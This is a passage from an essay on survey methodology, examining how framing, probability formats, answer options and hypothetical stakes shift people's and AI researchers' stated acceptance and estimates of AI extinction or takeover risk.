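We should therefore expect more people to accept a "90% chance that everyone survives" than a "10% chance that everyone dies". The online vote gives the odds of both outcomes, which probably reduces the effect. A pollster who mentions only survival also changes the meaning of the question, because a 90% chance that humanity survives could include many futures in which AI systems rule over people.

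### Percentages, "1 in N" and words

People also react differently when the same probability is written in a different format. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether they would discharge a patient who might become violent. When they read that such patients had a 20% chance of violence, 21% refused. When they read that 20 out of every 100 such patients would be violent, 41% refused, perhaps because they pictured the violent patients. Pighin and colleagues (2011) found that people judged a risk of 1 in 200 to be larger than a risk of 5 in 1,000.

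These results suggest that more people would refuse a "1 in 100" risk of takeover than a "1%" risk. A pollster could probably increase refusals further by pointing out that a 1% risk of extinction means 80 million deaths on average.

The format matters even more when people have to supply the number themselves. Karger and colleagues (2023) asked college graduates to estimate the risk of extinction from AI. Some first read examples of rare events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. A millionfold reduction would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million. Because the examples and the format changed together, we can't tell which mattered more.

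AI Impacts, a research organisation that surveys AI researchers, doubts that this undermines its own median of 5%, because someone who meant 0.0001% but felt they had to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%. It adds that the effect has appeared only once, and that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or slightly higher estimates.

This is a reasonable defence of a 5% estimate, but it makes low acceptance thresholds look less reliable. The effective altruists' median threshold was 1%, and someone whose real limit was 1 in 100,000 might also write 1%. A survey that offered very small odds would let people give such answers, though they might take the smaller numbers as a hint about what to choose.

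People seem to take hints from the answers they are offered. Schwarz and colleagues (1985) asked Germans how much television they watched each day. The share reporting more than two and a half hours was 16% when most of the options were for short times and 38% when most were for long times. The British gambles started at a 1 in 2 risk of death and became safer. They might have produced lower thresholds if they had started at 1 in a million. The Harvard audience chose from seven ranges, whereas the AI researchers could type any number. Kestin and Soares mention this as one possible reason for the gap between the two groups.

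Verbal answer options avoid false precision, but people can mean very different probabilities by the same phrase. In 1951 the intelligence analyst Sherman Kent asked colleagues what probability they had meant by a "serious possibility" in a report they had written together, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* presents Public First's poll as showing the odds Americans give to extinction, but the respondents chose only labels such as "significant risk".

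### Voluntary and imposed risks

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer acceptable risks from behaviour by comparing the benefits of various activities with deaths per hour of exposure. He concluded that, for the same benefit, the public accepts risks about 1,000 times higher from activities people choose, such as skiing and smoking, than from those imposed on them, such as electricity generation.

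Starr assumed that society had already reached an acceptable balance between risk and benefit, but people may put up with a danger because they don't know about it or can't avoid it. Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues tested the assumption in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978) by asking 76 people about 30 activities and technologies. Participants generally thought the existing risks were too high. They would tolerate more risk from activities that were voluntary, familiar, controllable or well understood.

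The psychologists later suggested that people might seem averse to imposed risks mostly because such risks are often also more catastrophic or less fairly shared. Otway and Cohen (1975) had already shown that Starr's numerical results depended heavily on how he handled the data. We can therefore learn little about any particular choice from the factor of 1,000. When the British participants chose for a whole population instead of only for themselves, their median threshold fell about twentyfold.

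All these explanations predict that people will be reluctant to accept a risk of AI takeover, because a takeover would be imposed on most people, unfamiliar, catastrophic and hard to control. More people would probably accept the risk if they imagined casting the deciding vote than if they imagined a company launching the system without asking them. Many people think it matters whether they consented, so this difference isn't purely a framing effect.

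### How wording changed AI researchers' estimates

The best evidence of wording effects in AI surveys concerns how likely people think a catastrophe is, not what risk they would accept. In 2023, AI Impacts assigned its three questions about extinction or disempowerment to researchers at random. In a separate question, the researchers assumed that high-level machine intelligence would exist, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports these results:

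| What researchers estimated | Number of answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, caused by human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The same, caused by AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Extremely bad outcomes, if high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

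The first two results are inconsistent, because disasters caused by a loss of control are only some of the disasters that AI might cause and so can't be more likely than all of them together. If wording made no difference, a gap between the means of 3.2 points or more would occur by chance in fewer than 1 in 100 surveys of this size. AI Impacts also found a gap in the same direction in 2022.

Naming a cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine. Tversky and Kahneman found in 1983 that people gave a higher probability to a deadly flood caused by an earthquake in California than to a deadly flood anywhere in North America. Some researchers may instead have misread the question as asking for the chance of extinction if people had already lost control.

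The doubling of the median overstates the effect. Researchers tend to give round numbers, so a small change in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. The mean was only about a fifth higher.

The last question shows a bigger difference. It covers every kind of extremely bad outcome and assumes very capable AI, so its answers should probably be at least as high as those in the first row, but the mean was little more than half as high. Nearly all the researchers answered both kinds of question, so a difference in who answered can't explain this. Having to leave room for good outcomes probably lowered their estimates of bad ones. A poll about accepting a gamble might also get more acceptance if it first asked respondents what could go well.

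AI Impacts published a new edition of its survey in September 2026, based on answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, the median for the general question had risen to 10%, but the mean had risen only from 16.2% to 18.3%. That 2.1-point rise is smaller than the 3.2-point gap between two wordings in the same year. Anyone who compares surveys with different questions could therefore easily mistake a wording effect for a change of opinion.

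The new edition is also a limited guide to what experts think. Only about 10% of the invited researchers responded. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less in the places where AI Impacts looks for participants.

Wording also has a large effect on experts' predictions about timing. In the new edition of the survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about every occupation, they gave the same chance by 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so a gap of 56 years is hard to justify. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys.

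### Are the researchers' questions alarmist?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them reflect the viewpoint of people who fear an existential catastrophe. Some require respondents to assume that someone will build high-level machine intelligence, which not every researcher expects. Dietterich thinks almost any answer to these questions could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubts that most respondents analyze the risk carefully.

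The assumption doesn't explain the most widely reported figures, because the three questions about extinction don't include it. The question that does include it produced the lowest mean. Dietterich's broader complaint is harder to dismiss, because any question about extinction draws attention to extinction. Portfolio mentions another survey in which more than 4,000 AI researchers could name any concern, and only 3% named existential risk as their main one. The two surveys may not conflict, since someone can see a 5% chance of extinction and still worry more about misinformation.

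Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, answered the survey and later regretted it. He complains that the questions don't specify how AI would cause extinction or what it would be able to do. But more detail wouldn't necessarily lower the estimates, since the one version of the question that named a cause got the highest ones.

AI Impacts reports that half the AI researchers it surveyed considered everyday risks, such as misinformation, before any question mentioned extinction. Researchers who had hardly thought about the social effects of very advanced AI gave the same median estimate of the risk, 5%, as everyone else. This makes it unlikely that the result came from worried researchers being more willing to take part. But the wording may still have had an effect, since people without a settled opinion may be the most easily influenced by it.

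### Could a six-point gap be noise?

When the amateur pollster asked about self-improving rather than superintelligent AI, support rose from 6% to 12%. This gap is probably not just noise. If wording had no effect, a gap this large would appear by chance less than once in 20 comparisons with 200 people per version, and about once in 1,000 with 500 people per version.

The fall in opposition, from 75% to 69%, is weaker evidence. With 200 people per version, chance alone would produce a gap that large in almost one in five comparisons. Weighting makes all these results less precise. The pollster also tried several wordings of other questions, which makes it more likely that at least one gap is a coincidence.

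Some wording changes made almost no difference, unlike the switch from robots to magic in the questions about abundance. When the pollster asked about changing one's appearance at will, mentioning looking like a celebrity changed the results by no more than one point. About seven in ten Americans in these surveys opposed building very powerful AI whether the question described robots or magic, so the six-point difference between those descriptions matters little for a yes-or-no poll. It matters more for estimating support, because it doubled the share of people in favor.

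### Russian roulette or surgery?

Suppose building superintelligence has a 1 in 6 chance of killing everyone. A critic might compare it to Russian roulette, and a supporter might compare it to surgery for a fatal illness with the same risk of death. Far more people would probably accept the surgery than play Russian roulette, but the difference would not necessarily be a framing effect.

The threshold formula shows why. Suppose a person values a healthy life at 100 and death at zero. If they are dying and value their remaining few months at 5, they should accept an operation with up to a 95% risk of death. If they are healthy and the prize for surviving Russian roulette would raise the value of their life to 102, they should play only if the risk of death is below about 2%. They can therefore accept the surgery and refuse the game at the same odds without contradicting themselves.

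In the disease problem, by contrast, only the wording differs. A student who saw both versions side by side would have no good reason to save 200 people for certain in one and gamble in the other. The two comparisons for superintelligence imply different outcomes if people refuse, so to choose between them we have to decide whether we are more like the patient or the healthy player.

The answer depends partly on whose survival matters. Everyone alive today will die without some medical breakthrough, which supports Bostrom's comparison with a patient. But humanity has no known fatal illness, so someone who cares mainly about humanity's future might think it is closer to the healthy player.

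Changing the alternative can have a large effect. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, support for a temporary ban was 42 points lower when the alternative was safety standards than when it was no regulation. A question about surgery and one about Russian roulette could produce a similar gap because their alternatives also differ.

The comparisons could also influence people through their associations, in addition to the alternative each one implies. Russian roulette sounds reckless and pointless, while surgery suggests a trained professional who wants the patient to live, which many people would not assume of an AI company. A pollster could measure this by using both comparisons and stating in each what would happen to people and to humanity without superintelligence. Any remaining difference in answers would be closer to a framing effect.

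### When people don't believe the scenario

Even a neutrally worded question about AI takeover is hypothetical, and many people may not accept its premises, such as the possibility of superhuman AI. Some might vote no because they think a cure for ageing is impossible, although they would accept the offer if they believed it. Others might vote yes because they think takeover is impossible and so see no risk in accepting.

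People may find the risk of AI takeover especially hard to take seriously. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about existential risk had the least potential to mobilise people in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children had the most. The researchers argue that people struggle to relate to a danger that nobody has experienced. They also suggest that reminders of death make people defensive, but this is doubtful because a large replication project, Many Labs 4 (2022), found no clear evidence of the effect they rely on.

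The test measured whether messages might lead people to act, so it can't show whether a frightening description would make people more or less willing to accept the risk. They might refuse because the scenario scares them, or accept because it seems too much like science fiction to worry about.

Better surveys can reduce this problem but not remove it. Pollsters can ask respondents afterwards whether they believed the stated odds, and compare those who did with those who didn't. They can also explain how a takeover might happen, but the explanation could make a takeover seem more likely, as naming a cause may have done with the AI researchers.

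### Weak grasp of probabilities

Some people struggle with even simple probabilities. Lipkus, Samsa and Rimer (2001) tested well-educated Americans, and 16% to 20% of them gave wrong answers to the easiest questions about the size of a risk, such as which of 1%, 5% and 10% is the largest.

Pollsters can reduce this problem a lot by showing a risk as coloured dots in a grid of 1,000, including a practice question, and asking each person about several levels of risk. Anyone who accepts a 10% risk but refuses a 1% risk of the same outcome has probably misunderstood, so their answers deserve little weight. Even with these methods, people may not have an intuitive sense of how small a risk of 1 in a million is.

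### Opinions formed on the spot

Many respondents will never have thought about the question. Bishop and colleagues (1980) asked Americans about the "Public Affairs Act of 1975", which did not exist, and about a third gave an opinion. AI takeover is a real topic, but few people seem to think much about AI compared with other problems. Trippenbach and colleagues report that, in surveys of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, the public considered AI less important than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

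A clear "don't know" option would remove some of these answers. Pollsters could also give people balanced information and time to discuss it, then ask again weeks later to see whether their answers are stable. But this would measure what people think after learning about the issue, which may differ from what the public thinks now. The setting also affects the answers, as the shift in the Harvard audience's estimates showed.

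### Nothing at stake

Respondents lose nothing if they accept a hypothetical risk of extinction. In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (2002), the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury tested how much this matters by asking people to choose between safer and riskier gambles. People became much more cautious as the amounts grew if the money was real, but larger amounts hardly changed their choices if it was imaginary.

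If people react the same way to a gamble on superintelligence, their stated thresholds will be higher than those they would act on. The experiment is only a rough guide, because it involved at most a few hundred dollars and nobody could die. Someone might also make the opposite error, refusing the gamble in a survey because caution sounds responsible but accepting it if they were dying of cancer.

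Better study design can do less about this limit than about the others, because researchers can't expose respondents to the risks of human extinction they say they would accept. Researchers can tell respondents that policymakers will see the results, which gives respondents some reason to answer carefully. They can also study real choices, such as whether people join risky drug trials.
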